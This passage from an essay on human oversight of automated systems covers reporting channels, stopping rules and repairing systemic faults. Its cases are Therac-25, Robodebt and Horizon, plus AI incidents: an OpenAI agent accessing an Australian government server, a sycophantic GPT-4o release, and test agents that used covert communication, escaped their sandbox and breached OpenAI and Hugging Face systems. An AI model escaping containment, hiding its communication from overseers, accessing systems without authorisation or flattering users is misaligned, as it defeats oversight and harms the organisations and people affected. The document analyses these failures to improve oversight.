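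The email introduced the matter as a security vulnerability found in a review of model activity. It also said that an OpenAI model had accessed files, and it offered the agency a briefing and supporting evidence. But the agency's cybersecurity team began by checking whether the vulnerability was real, as is normal for a tip from a stranger. Staff might have treated it as an incident from the start if the subject line had said that an outside company's system had gained access to the server.

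Services Australia said it checked the inbox daily. Checks 24 hours apart would have found the email within a day, but it waited 35.5 hours, so either the checks came at irregular times or someone missed it on Thursday. Staff saw the email on Friday afternoon and began triage, but initial validation did not start until Monday.

The agency already had an operations centre that worked around the clock, and analysts there continued the investigation on Monday night, but the agency had not connected the inbox to it. If messages had gone directly to the centre, the agency could have saved most of the first 35 hours and perhaps the weekend as well. A central desk of this kind would have been the best way to receive reports.

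On Tuesday 15 September, the agency confirmed the flaw and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cybersecurity and intelligence agency. Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible for Services Australia, heard about it on 17 September, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's agent hacked into an Australian government website*. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the country's AI Safety Institute did not learn of the incident until nine days after the email.

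These last days probably did little to delay the repair, because the agency had started strengthening its defences by Monday and didn't need the prime minister's approval to change a web server. But OpenAI's models had also accessed the websites of other Australian public bodies, and a national coordinator is better placed than one agency to check who else has a problem. If a rule had required agencies to report any suspected outside access to the coordinator within a day of triage, that office would have become involved on about 12 September, a week earlier.

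Neither side seems to have checked that the other had understood. Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September, 12 days after the email had offered them, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), a blog post that cites the Guardian. OpenAI could have phoned after a day without a reply. A hospital laboratory that leaves a critical result in an inbox has not finished its job until someone on the ward confirms receiving it.

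Both sides have admitted faults. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and said it should have handled its response better. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said Altman had acknowledged that OpenAI's protocols "were not up to scratch". Gallagher accepted that the agency could manage the inbox better, since staff checked it only once a day and it tended to attract hoaxes.

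Kwon also said that OpenAI had learned to inform people even when it has only partial information. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), the company now notifies affected organisations immediately and updates them regularly, and it has separately published a framework for disclosing such incidents. By the October hearing, it had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. With so many recipients, some will be no better prepared than Services Australia was, so OpenAI will need to track which ones have replied.

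### A fix within one business day

A report to OpenAI the year before got a much faster response. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI systems, was examining ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks for users on a computer. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says CAISI found two security flaws and reported them immediately, and that OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

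CAISI and OpenAI had set up a reporting channel before they needed it. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, planned to give OpenAI and Anthropic feedback on possible safety improvements under agreements from 2024. CAISI had been evaluating OpenAI's models for more than a year and had early access to ChatGPT Agent to learn how the product worked. When the report came, OpenAI knew who had sent it and had good reason to take it seriously. OpenAI also owned the product and could change it without asking anyone else.

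The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had a similar arrangement for testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. From May to August 2025, the two teams met about once a week, and the testers worked directly with OpenAI's technical staff. The institute sent more than a dozen detailed reports. After triaging them, OpenAI changed the product in some cases and retrained its automated filters in others. It then gave the testers new versions to examine.

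The one-day figure applies only to CAISI's two findings. OpenAI doesn't say how long it took to deal with the British reports, and retraining a filter may well take longer than correcting a product's code. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) confirms that CAISI's testing with the UK institute led to concrete security improvements but gives no repair times.

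The company chose to publicise these two fixes, so they are also weak evidence of its usual speed. The day is counted from when CAISI reported the flaws, not from when it first saw signs of them. The testers initially thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, and reported them after further analysis showed otherwise. Like OpenAI in 2026, they investigated before telling anyone, though how long that took is not public.

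The incentives also differed. In 2025 OpenAI was receiving help with a product that its customers were using, so it had good reason to act quickly. In 2026 it had to tell a foreign government that its model had broken into a public website, and the government later examined whether the company had broken the law. Regular meetings with Services Australia would have given OpenAI someone to call but would not have removed its reasons for waiting. A deadline for the first notice would have addressed those reasons more directly.

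Each organisation that a company's systems might affect can publish a contact for urgent incidents that reaches someone on duty, and keep it separate from the inbox for ordinary tips. Companies need such contacts because they can't hold weekly meetings with all of them. Services Australia could have published the phone number of the operations centre it already had.

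## Authority to pause or change the system

Even if a report reaches the right person, nothing gets fixed unless that person is allowed to act on it. An overseer may hold any of four powers, and organisations often grant one without the others.

| Power | What it does | Who should normally hold it | What goes wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override one output | Corrects a single result | The person handling the case | People who need permission let errors through |
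| Pause the system | Stops all or part of it for now | Anyone on duty to watch it, however junior | A manager with targets to meet waits too long |
| Block a release | Keeps a new version out of use | Someone whose pay and career don't depend on the launch | The launch team approves its own work |
| Order a repair | Makes engineers change the system | The owner, who controls the staff and the budget | Nobody carries out the order |

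The power to pause should be the most widely shared of the last three, because people need it in a hurry and can easily undo a pause. For example, a radiologist might be allowed to switch off the AI tool for one make of scanner, and the owner would have to review that decision the same day.

The old version usually keeps working when a release is blocked, so the person who decides has time to gather evidence. That person's independence therefore matters more than speed. A hospital that buys its software can order a repair only if its contract with the vendor allows it.

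Each power is weaker without the others. If an overseer can pause a system but nobody will repair it, pressure builds to switch it back on with the fault still there. Someone who can only block releases can keep new faults out but has to leave a faulty version running. Going back to the previous version often solves both problems for a while, if engineers have kept that version working.

### Less proof to pause than to resume

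Suppose that pausing a working system costs $1,000 an hour in lost work, and that leaving a faulty one running does $49,000 of damage an hour. At a 2% chance of a fault, the expected damage from running the system (0.02 × $49,000) and the expected cost of pausing it needlessly (0.98 × $1,000) are both $980 an hour. If the chance of a fault is higher than 2%, pausing is cheaper on average.

The same 2% threshold applies to restarting. One odd log entry may justify a pause, but the system should then stay off until people are 98% sure that it is sound. If a faulty system did only $1,000 of damage an hour, the threshold would be 50%, and pausing would need about as much proof as restarting.

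The case for pausing early is stronger when the harm can't be undone. A company can restart a paused system an hour later, but it can't recall private data that someone has copied. One fault is also a reason to suspect others, so fixing the known fault may not bring the risk below the threshold.

A pause also delays correct decisions, as in the earlier example about delay, so pausing is practical only if people can manage without the system for a while. A benefits agency that has laid off its caseworkers may have no other way to pay people. An organisation that wants overseers to use a stop button therefore has to keep a fallback ready.

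False stops also add up, but faster diagnosis shortens them without making anyone slower to stop. Suppose a laboratory's monitors raise ten severe alerts a week, nine of them false. Responders clear six of the false alerts without stopping anything, but pause the tests for four hours for each of the other three. The laboratory loses 12 hours a week, or about 7% of its running time. If better logs let responders clear those three in an hour each, it loses less than 2%.

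A person with the authority to stop a system may still hesitate to use it. Everyone can see the hours lost to a mistaken stop and who caused them, but nobody can point to the accident that a good stop prevented. Competition adds to the pressure. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one AI developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. That is a serious argument about halting development for months, but it has little bearing on whether to stop one test for an afternoon.

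### Settling the matter in advance

People can agree on a stopping rule before anyone has a particular deadline to defend. Jeffrey Liker's *The Toyota Way* (2004) describes a well-known example from Toyota's car plants. An assembly worker who notices a problem pulls a cord. A light shows which station needs help, but the line keeps moving. A team leader then has until the car reaches the end of that station to deal with the problem and cancel the stop, perhaps 15 to 30 seconds on a line that builds a car a minute. Otherwise, that section of the line halts automatically. Small stocks of cars between sections let the rest of the plant keep working for several minutes, so one pull rarely stops everything.

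A worker needs only a suspicion to pull the cord. The line then stops after an interval unless a leader comes and finds a reason to keep it running. Most pulls cause almost no disruption, so a mistaken pull usually does little harm. The delay is safe because the car can't leave the station before the interval ends. An AI system that can do harm within seconds would need to lose its access to the outside world immediately, before people decide what else to do.

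The cord works only if managers want people to use it. Liker describes a manager who joined Toyota's Kentucky plant from General Motors, where he had learned never to stop the line. After a period with no stops, the plant's president told him he must be hiding problems. Liker's account is descriptive, and it is hard to separate the cord's effect from that of everything else Toyota does.

Software teams can limit releases with an error budget, an agreed amount of failure that a service may have in a given period. In an example policy from Google's *The Site Reliability Workbook* (2018), a service has to handle 99.9% of requests successfully over four weeks, so it can fail 1,000 requests out of a million. If it fails more than that, the team freezes all changes and releases, apart from security fixes and repairs to the most urgent faults, until the service is back within its target. If people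 disagree about the calculation or what to do, the chief technology officer decides.

The budget settles a long-running disagreement between developers, who want to release new features, and reliability engineers, who know that changes cause many failures. Developers who use up the budget with a careless release have to wait for their next one, so they have their own reason to be careful. The budget covers a moving four-week window, so one very bad day can freeze releases for most of a month.

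An error budget has limits as a safeguard for AI. Freezing releases leaves the current version running with its faults. The budget also covers only failures that somebody measures. In the Claude faults of August 2025, a simple count of failed requests would have missed the poor answers because the servers had still returned a response. A budget also treats failures as interchangeable, which is reasonable for web pages that don't load but not for missed brain bleeds.

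A hospital could use an error budget for ordinary errors. It might agree with its vendor that if radiologists correct more than 2% of the tool's findings in a month, the vendor will add no new features until it has dealt with the cause. For irreversible harm, the hospital would need something closer to Toyota's cord, where a single problem is enough to stop the production line.

### A release that testers had doubts about

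On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. It flattered them and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

Before the launch, the model did well in automated tests, and a small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but they hadn't identified flattery as the problem, and OpenAI had no pre-launch test for it. The company chose to launch the model based on the favourable results despite the testers' unease, and later called that the wrong decision.

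The measurements were weaker evidence than they seemed. Many people enjoy flattery, so a trial that records which version users prefer may favour a model because it flatters them. The testers' impressions were vague, but they were the only evidence against release. OpenAI had some warning and the power to block the release, but it had no agreed way to weigh a tester's impression against favourable measurements.

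OpenAI watched the new version for two days and by Sunday 27 April had concluded that it was not behaving as intended. That night, staff changed the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid further problems.

OpenAI then changed its approval process. It said it would explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch. Problems such as deception, unreliability and unsuitable personality would be reasons to block a launch, even if staff couldn't measure them precisely and user trials looked good. The company also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let volunteers try some models before the general launch.

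Testers' concerns now have a formal place in the decision, but OpenAI did not specify how many testers must be uneasy, or how uneasy they must be, to stop a launch. A rule like Toyota's would remove some of that doubt. For example, the rule could delay a launch by a week if two testers independently objected, unless someone identified what was bothering them and showed it was harmless.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

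The following year, OpenAI staff had to decide whether to stop a system that was already running. In July 2026, AI agents that the company was testing for cybersecurity skills escaped their isolated test environment and broke into systems belonging to OpenAI and Hugging Face. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They describe what staff saw beforehand and what they did about it.

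| Date (2026) | What people saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised way to communicate, and cases of disallowed internet access | The tests continued |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents in a cybersecurity test | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 4–6 July | Agents' activity had knocked out an internal service, and responders found that the agents had compromised it | They took the service offline, closed the weaknesses they had found and rebuilt it |
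| 7 July | No known problem remained | OpenAI resumed cybersecurity tests |
| 11–13 July | Nobody at OpenAI noticed the breach of Hugging Face | The tests continued |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that someone had broken in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the breach affected its own data |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to discover that its own agents were involved | It began stopping the tests and told Hugging Face |

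The breach began 46 days after the sighting in May, 14 days after the June alert and four days after the restart. OpenAI writes in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in its summary that they "should have", which comes closer to admitting a mistake.

### Whether information, authority or a rule was missing

WIRED reports that after the May sighting, staff apparently did not escalate the discovery to the appropriate safety and security leaders. OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, wrote that the security team did not know about the agents' covert communication when it dealt with the July outage. OpenAI's accounts agree that the leaders in charge of the response did not know how the agents were communicating or why it mattered.

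Missing information explains the decision on 27 June less well. Responders had traced the alert to a particular test and to the same unauthorised communication, and still advised against stopping. They may have done so because the test was meant to measure whether models could find and exploit security flaws, which would have made some alarming activity seem normal. A stopping rule would have helped here by listing events that end any test, whatever its purpose, such as an agent reaching a part of the network it should not have access to.

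It is harder to tell whether anyone lacked authority. OpenAI writes that the on-call staff "advised" against stopping, so they may have had the power to stop the test, or only to make a recommendation. The company itself could certainly pause a model. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 20 July 2026) describes how the company suspended internal access to a different model after seeing new kinds of failure that its tests hadn't caught, and then built new tests. But that doesn't show that an engineer on call over a weekend could have done the same.

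The restart on 7 July was at least as important as the decision in June. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem. Responders had dealt with the weaknesses they knew about, but the agents had internet access again within about a day of the restart. The fixes were good evidence that the old problem was gone, but weak evidence that it was safe to resume. If the people who approved the restart had known about the May sighting, they might have asked whether the agents would look for another way out.

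This also makes it hard to say what a stop in June would have achieved. It would have come two weeks before the breach, but if OpenAI had restarted the test after a quick repair, as it did in July, the stop might only have delayed the breach.

The public record also doesn't show whom the May team told, who made the final decision on 27 June, or whether that day's findings reached the people who handled the outage eight days later. When WIRED asked why staff had not flagged the communication, a spokesperson repeated the company's statement about hindsight. OpenAI invited two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate, but asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). No outside investigator has therefore published a review of the decisions in May and June. In August,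 OpenAI said it was still examining how its own processes had shaped its response.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI has since announced new rules for alerting staff and stopping experiments. Automated monitors now read the reasoning and actions of its more capable models during training and tests that involve tools. The company aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the monitors detecting something worrying. The most severe alerts page safety, security and research staff at any hour, and those staff can end the experiment. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

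As with Toyota's cord, the default is now to stop when time runs out. On 27 June, responders had confirmed that the activity was real, so they could not have dismissed the alert as false. The new rule would have required them to pause the test, but only if the alert had been classed among the most severe. The rule's value depends heavily on which behaviours are assigned to each severity level, which OpenAI is still working out.

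The two half-hours add up to an hour between detection and a pause. That would have been fast enough to interrupt most of the Hugging Face breach, much of which took place within 13 hours, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. An hour may be too slow next time, so OpenAI is building a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers the page. It wants severe cases to eventually trigger a shutdown without waiting for a person.

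OpenAI also says that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, because its earlier monitors did not cover these tests. But after learning about the breach, OpenAI improved the monitors it used in its investigation, and monitors that can detect that incident may do worse on the next one.

Stopping the model was slow even after OpenAI had decided to do it. OpenAI began shutting down the tests on 19 July and by 23 July thought it had shut down everything that used that family of models. It then found another version, which it shut down on 29 July. Someone with the authority to stop a model also needs a list of every place where it is running. OpenAI is developing tools that let responders find and halt tests by the type of task, agent or workload.

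Restarting paused work has become much harder at OpenAI. In early July, the company restarted its tests two days after opening a security incident. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it halted one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and reviewed paused work case by case before letting it resume. In August it was still holding back its largest planned training run until smaller ones provided more evidence that its models behaved as intended.

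OpenAI says the new security measures have caused great cost and delay. Monitoring alone uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work it covers. The company has promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart, but its public statements don't name the people who hold those powers.

### Who can stop a release or a training run

The large AI companies publish frameworks for managing the most severe risks from their models, and these set out who makes the formal decisions.

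| Company | Who decides on a release | When work on a model must slow or stop |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its leadership, on the advice of an internal safety group and under the oversight of a board committee | If the model reaches a "Critical" level of capability and lacks adequate safeguards |
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, with the board and a trust in some cases | In two situations that depend on what competitors are doing |
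| Google DeepMind | Internal governance bodies | If a model with dangerous capabilities lacks adequate security against theft |

Under OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group reviews safeguards. The group can recommend approving a release, running more tests or strengthening protections, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. The company's leaders can reject this advice. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees their decisions, and OpenAI said in 2024 that the committee could delay a release until the company had addressed safety concerns.

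OpenAI used the framework to slow down a model in August 2026. It announced that it "cannot rule out" critical cybersecurity capabilities in Astra, which it had not yet released. Without waiting for proof that the model was dangerous, it paused internal work that did not meet its stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The same month, it dissolved the team that monitored catastrophic risks and gave its duties to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). That doesn't change who has the formal power to stop a release, but it may affect how well informed they are. OpenAI also plans to revise the framework.

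At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer jointly decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. The policy has no rule for resolving disagreements between them. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects most of the directors, normally learn of the decision afterwards. Both must approve in advance if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks. This extra check is sensible because executives under commercial pressure could use that argument to justify almost any decision to go ahead.

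Anthropic's rules on pausing used to be stricter. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the company originally committed to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Since February 2026, it has committed to delaying highly capable models only if it has a clear lead over its competitors or strong evidence that all of them have strong safety measures, though it says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition is met, so these commitments may rarely force it to stop.

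Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires an assessment of a new model's dangerous capabilities before its first release outside the company. An "appropriate governance function" can exempt some low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. Before a full release of a model with critical capabilities, a governance body must approve a written argument that the company has reduced severe risks to an acceptable level, according to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*. The company can continue to develop such a model without the safeguards required for release, as long as it adequately protects the model's weights (its learned parameters) against theft. A commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the new section on governance thin and criticises the framework's reliance on internal judgement.

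These arrangements might not have changed the decision on 27 June. They mainly cover whether a model is too dangerous to release or develop further, which senior people can take weeks to decide. Whether a test ends the same night depends on the on-call staff and their rules, so OpenAI's paging rule may matter more in practice than its framework.

The main weakness in release decisions is that the executives who make them are also responsible for the company's commercial success. Anthropic comes closest to giving a safety officer a veto, since its Responsible Scaling Officer has to approve relevant decisions. A company could go further and let a safety officer's block stand until the board overturned it in writing. Some blocks would be mistaken, but they would delay a release by only a few days if the board could meet that quickly.

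## Repairing the system and not only the single case

An organisation can correct errors one at a time for years while its system keeps making them. A radiologist's override or a successful appeal to a tribunal corrects one case but leaves the software unchanged.

Often nobody counts the corrections together, because they are recorded in separate patient files, call logs and case records that don't identify the system behind the error. Each complainant then looks unusual, because the person handling the complaint sees only that one and can usually find something particular about it, such as an irregular job or a missed letter. Even someone who suspects a pattern may have no way to reach the people who set the rules. A tribunal member can cancel a debt but can't order an agency to rewrite its software.

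Correcting single cases can also reduce the pressure to repair the system. The people who complain most persistently are the most likely to get their own cases corrected, and then they have less reason to keep complaining. The remaining errors affect people who didn't notice them or didn't have the energy to object.

This happened with a radiation machine in North America, a debt scheme in Australia and an accounting system in Britain, though a different link was missing each time.

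### Hospitals that did not hear about each other

The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine for treating cancer built by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), gave six people massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, and some of them died. Leveson writes in *Medical Devices* that nobody ever officially investigated the accidents. The fullest account, Leveson and Turner's *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), reconstructs what each hospital learned from the manufacturer.

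| Overdose | Hospital | What the hospital learned |
|---|---|---|
| June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | The physicist asked whether the machine could have failed to spread its beam. AECL's engineers said it could not. |
| July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | AECL could not reproduce the fault. It suspected a switch and altered its machines. |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | AECL wrote in February 1986 that its machine could not have caused the injury, and that there had apparently been no similar ones. |
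| March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | The physicist recalled AECL staff telling him that they knew of no overdoses by a Therac-25. |
| April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | The physicist and the machine's operator reproduced the fault themselves. |
| January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | By then the hospitals knew about the Tyler overdoses. A different software fault caused this one. |

By February 1986, three hospitals had each seen one unexplained injury. Anyone who knew about all three would have suspected the machine. But the staff at Yakima had only one patient with a strange burn and a letter from the manufacturer ruling out its machine as the cause, so it was reasonable for them to look for another.

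Staff at Tyler checked for an electrical problem, found none, and began treating patients again on 7 April. The second overdose came four days later. The physicist and the operator now had two cases with the same error message, and they reproduced the failure by repeating what the operator had typed. Tyler was the first hospital where the same people saw two overdoses, which helps explain why the fault was found there. A list of reported injuries, open to every hospital with a Therac-25, could have let staff compare the cases months earlier. AECL could have telephoned all its customers in a day, since only 11 of the machines were in use.

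It is less clear what AECL's own staff knew. The company had dealt with the Hamilton accident eight months earlier, so Leveson and Turner found its answer to the Tyler physicist odd. But its engineers seem to have believed their machine could not overdose anyone. *The Therac-25 Incidents*, an account of the causes, points out that the first safety analysis left out the software and investigators at first looked only at the hardware.

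After the second Tyler accident, AECL sent its customers a letter telling them to stop using one key to edit treatments. The FDA objected that the letter did not describe the defect or the danger. Without that information, the letter gave hospitals no reason to look harder at other odd behaviour.

### Rulings that cancelled one debt each

Robodebt was the popular name for a scheme that Australia began in 2015 to recover overpaid welfare benefits. The Department of Human Services (DHS), now Services Australia, compared the earnings people reported each fortnight with their tax records. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) explains that the software spread a person's annual income evenly over all the fortnights in the year. If the average was higher than the reported figure, DHS asked the person to prove that they had reported correctly, and demanded repayment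 if they didn't.

Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, lost the job, and correctly reported no earnings during 13 fortnights on benefits. Averaged over the whole year, the income is A$1,000 a fortnight, so this person appears to have hidden A$13,000. Many people on benefits have irregular earnings like this, and the law required DHS to use their actual earnings for each fortnight.

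DHS used to raise about 20,000 debts a year by hand, and the automated scheme raised that many in a week. Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, puts the total at 794,000 unfounded debts, raised against 526,000 people. Repayments, cancelled debts and compensation have come to about A$2.4 billion.

People could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which looked at each decision afresh. Carney, a law professor who was then a tribunal member, ruled in March 2017 that the averaging was unlawful, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. Other members agreed, although the counts vary. Carney gives about 210 adverse rulings, and a minister gives 424 in the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*. The Canberra Times reports that the Royal Commission counted 431 cases in which members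 were not satisfied with averaged debts and 114 in which they accepted averaging. By that count, members were not satisfied in 79% of cases.

Each ruling settled one person's debt, and DHS went on averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal's first-tier hearings were private, so one person's win did little to help others. DHS could have appealed to the second tier, where the hearing and the ruling would have been public, but Carney says it never did. He and the Royal Commission both concluded that DHS avoided appealing on purpose because a public defeat could have brought down the whole scheme. DHS also delayed the formal decisions that people needed before they could appeal outside the department. Only about one debt in 2,000 reached the tribunal.

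Some officials didn't know about the rulings. The woman who ran DHS's internal reviews admitted to the Royal Commission that she had never read a key 2017 decision against the scheme, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) quotes the Royal Commission's finding that the departments had no system for reviewing tribunal decisions or raising significant ones with senior officers.

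The cases were also hard to count because DHS had not tagged debts that came from averaging. Staff who later had to find the tribunal cases read through files by hand, looking for suspiciously steady earnings. Carney notes that this was not feasible for internal reviews. As a result, nobody knows how many people lost at that stage or gave up after it.

### What officials did with legal advice

The Department of Social Services (DSS) was responsible for welfare policy. LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* reports that lawyers advised the department in November 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging "did not accord with legislation".

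| Date | Advice | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| November 2014 | Averaging did not accord with the law | In March 2015 ministers approved a proposal that mentioned neither averaging nor the legal problem |
| Early 2017 | A second opinion supported the scheme. The Royal Commission found it incorrect, and found that someone had put pressure on the lawyer | DSS gave the Commonwealth Ombudsman both opinions, with a false account of why they differed |
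| August 2018 | An outside law firm's draft found no proper legal basis for the averaged debts | DSS never had the draft put into final form |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advised that parts of the averaging process broke the law | The scheme stopped soon afterwards |

DHS had paused the scheme in January 2017 to improve it, and resumed it after the Ombudsman concluded in April that it was operating lawfully. The Solicitor-General's advice came two and a half years after Carney's first ruling. In 2021 a Federal Court judge said the government could have avoided much hardship by heeding the tribunal, or by appealing so that a court could settle the question.

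The *Report* of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. Its preface, quoted in APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024), describes "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. It also calls the Ombudsman, the tribunal and other checks ineffective at hindering the scheme.

The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which found that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and cleared the other four. It found that a DHS general manager had intentionally misled DSS staff in 2015 while they prepared the proposal for ministers, and that another official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The NACC judged the cases on the balance of probabilities, and concluded that there was too little admissible evidence to prove a crime against either official.

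### A helpline and 1,000 convictions

Horizon is the accounting system Fujitsu supplied to the UK Post Office. Faults in the software made money appear to be missing, and sub-postmasters, who run branches under contract, had to cover any shortfall it showed. The public inquiry estimated that about 1,000 people were wrongfully prosecuted and convicted between 1999 and 2015 (Payne, 2025, *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes*).

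Sub-postmasters who couldn't explain a shortfall would ring the Post Office's helpline. Many have since said that the person who answered told them nobody else had this problem. One of them, Jo Hamilton, has said she followed the helpline's instructions and watched a shortfall of about £2,000 double on her screen.

Callers could not check whether other branches had the same problem. Many paid the shortfall from their savings or covered it up, because the alternative was to blame a national computer system on the evidence of one branch. Yet the helpline was one of the few places that received calls from different branches. If its staff had logged each unexplained shortfall under a common code, someone could have counted them and asked Fujitsu to examine the branches as a group.

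The inquiry published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. Its chair, Sir Wyn Williams, found that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the original Horizon could make errors. The Post Office nevertheless "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". Some employees also knew of faults in its 2010 replacement. City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system* reports that Fujitsu staff knew about bugs too.

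Notes of a 2010 meeting between Post Office and Fujitsu staff, which came out in later litigation, describe a fault that had affected about 40 branches. According to the notes, branches could lose confidence in Horizon if the fault became widely known, and this could affect court cases in which sub-postmasters were disputing Horizon's figures. The staff had already grouped the cases and identified the cause, but one of their worries was that sub-postmasters would find out.

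The first volume of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's report mainly covers the harm to victims and their compensation. It records that 59 people contemplated suicide and finds a "real possibility" that 13 killed themselves because of what they went through. The Inquiry's *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025) adds that the Post Office held some people liable for small sums while others went to prison. Claimants had received about £1.73 billion by 30 September 2026, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*.

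The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry will publish its remaining volumes together, after the people it criticises have had a chance to respond. It had not published them by 30 November 2026, when the police were focusing on 15 suspects (Rowe, *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe*), so its full account of who knew about which errors, and what they did, is still to come. The Post Office has accepted part of the blame. Its chair, Nigel Railton, said in a statement that it "did not listen to postmasters" (Post Office, 2025).

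### Ignorance and decisions not to act

A better channel can inform people who don't know about a fault, but it helps much less when they already know and have decided to accept it. After a failure like these, an organisation should therefore ask early whether anyone with authority over the system already knew about the fault.

The hospitals in Yakima and Tyler could stop using their Therac-25 radiation therapy machines at any time, but they didn't know about the injuries at other hospitals. They would probably have stopped if they had received the reports.

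In Robodebt, a weekly summary of tribunal rulings might have informed the head of internal reviews, who hadn't read the important ruling, but it would have been of little use to officials who had known about the legal problem since 2014 and kept it from ministers or the Ombudsman. Some of the people who knew about Horizon's errors worked for the two organisations that sub-postmasters depended on for help. The Post Office also brought prosecutions itself, so admitting a fault could have undermined its own cases.

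Leaders can also create ignorance by discouraging bad news, and years later it may be hard to tell whether a manager missed a report or arranged not to see it.

Even so, a good channel can make inaction harder to hide. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that within three months of receiving draft legal advice, a department should either have it finalised or record its reasons for not doing so. An official could still ignore the advice, but would have to put that in writing. In its *Government Response to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the Australian Government accepted 56 recommendations, at least in principle. But it refused to end the automatic secrecy of cabinet documents, and Carney warns that crucial details of a future scheme could stay hidden in them.

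Australia's new tribunal, which opened in October 2024, can publish important welfare rulings and refer systemic problems to ministers, agencies and an advisory council. Agencies then have three months to report what they have done. Carney sees this as a considerable advance but points out that nothing guarantees that the problems will be fixed.

The first referral illustrates his point. It concerned how DSS assigned people's earnings to particular fortnights, which an August 2024 ruling had called into question. DSS suspended recovery of the affected debts. The Commonwealth Ombudsman reports that it then announced it would recalculate them using its own reading of the law instead of the tribunal's. The advisory council decided not to hold an inquiry. British ministers similarly refused to change the Universal Credit benefit after adverse findings about irregular earnings, saying that rebuilding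 the system would cost too much.

In these later disputes, the information reached the right people within months, and they openly disagreed with it or judged the repair too expensive. Open refusal is better than concealment because opponents can see the decision and challenge it. But a faster or clearer report would not have changed the decision. When the owner refuses to act, the people affected need a court or some other body that the owner doesn't control. More than 500 sub-postmasters had to sue the Post Office before it agreed to pay them £58 million, most of which went on legal fees.

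### Turning cases into a pattern

When the problem is ignorance, fairly simple record-keeping helps, and the best time to start is when someone corrects a case. A radiologist who overrides the AI tool could choose a reason from a short list, such as a missed bleed, a calcium deposit mistaken for blood, a blurred scan, or "other". The software could automatically add the make of scanner and the version of the tool. A radiologist would have no reason to mention the scanner, but it is the detail that connects the eight missed bleeds in the earlier example. Somebody should also read a sample of the "other" cases, because a new kind of fault won't be on the list yet.

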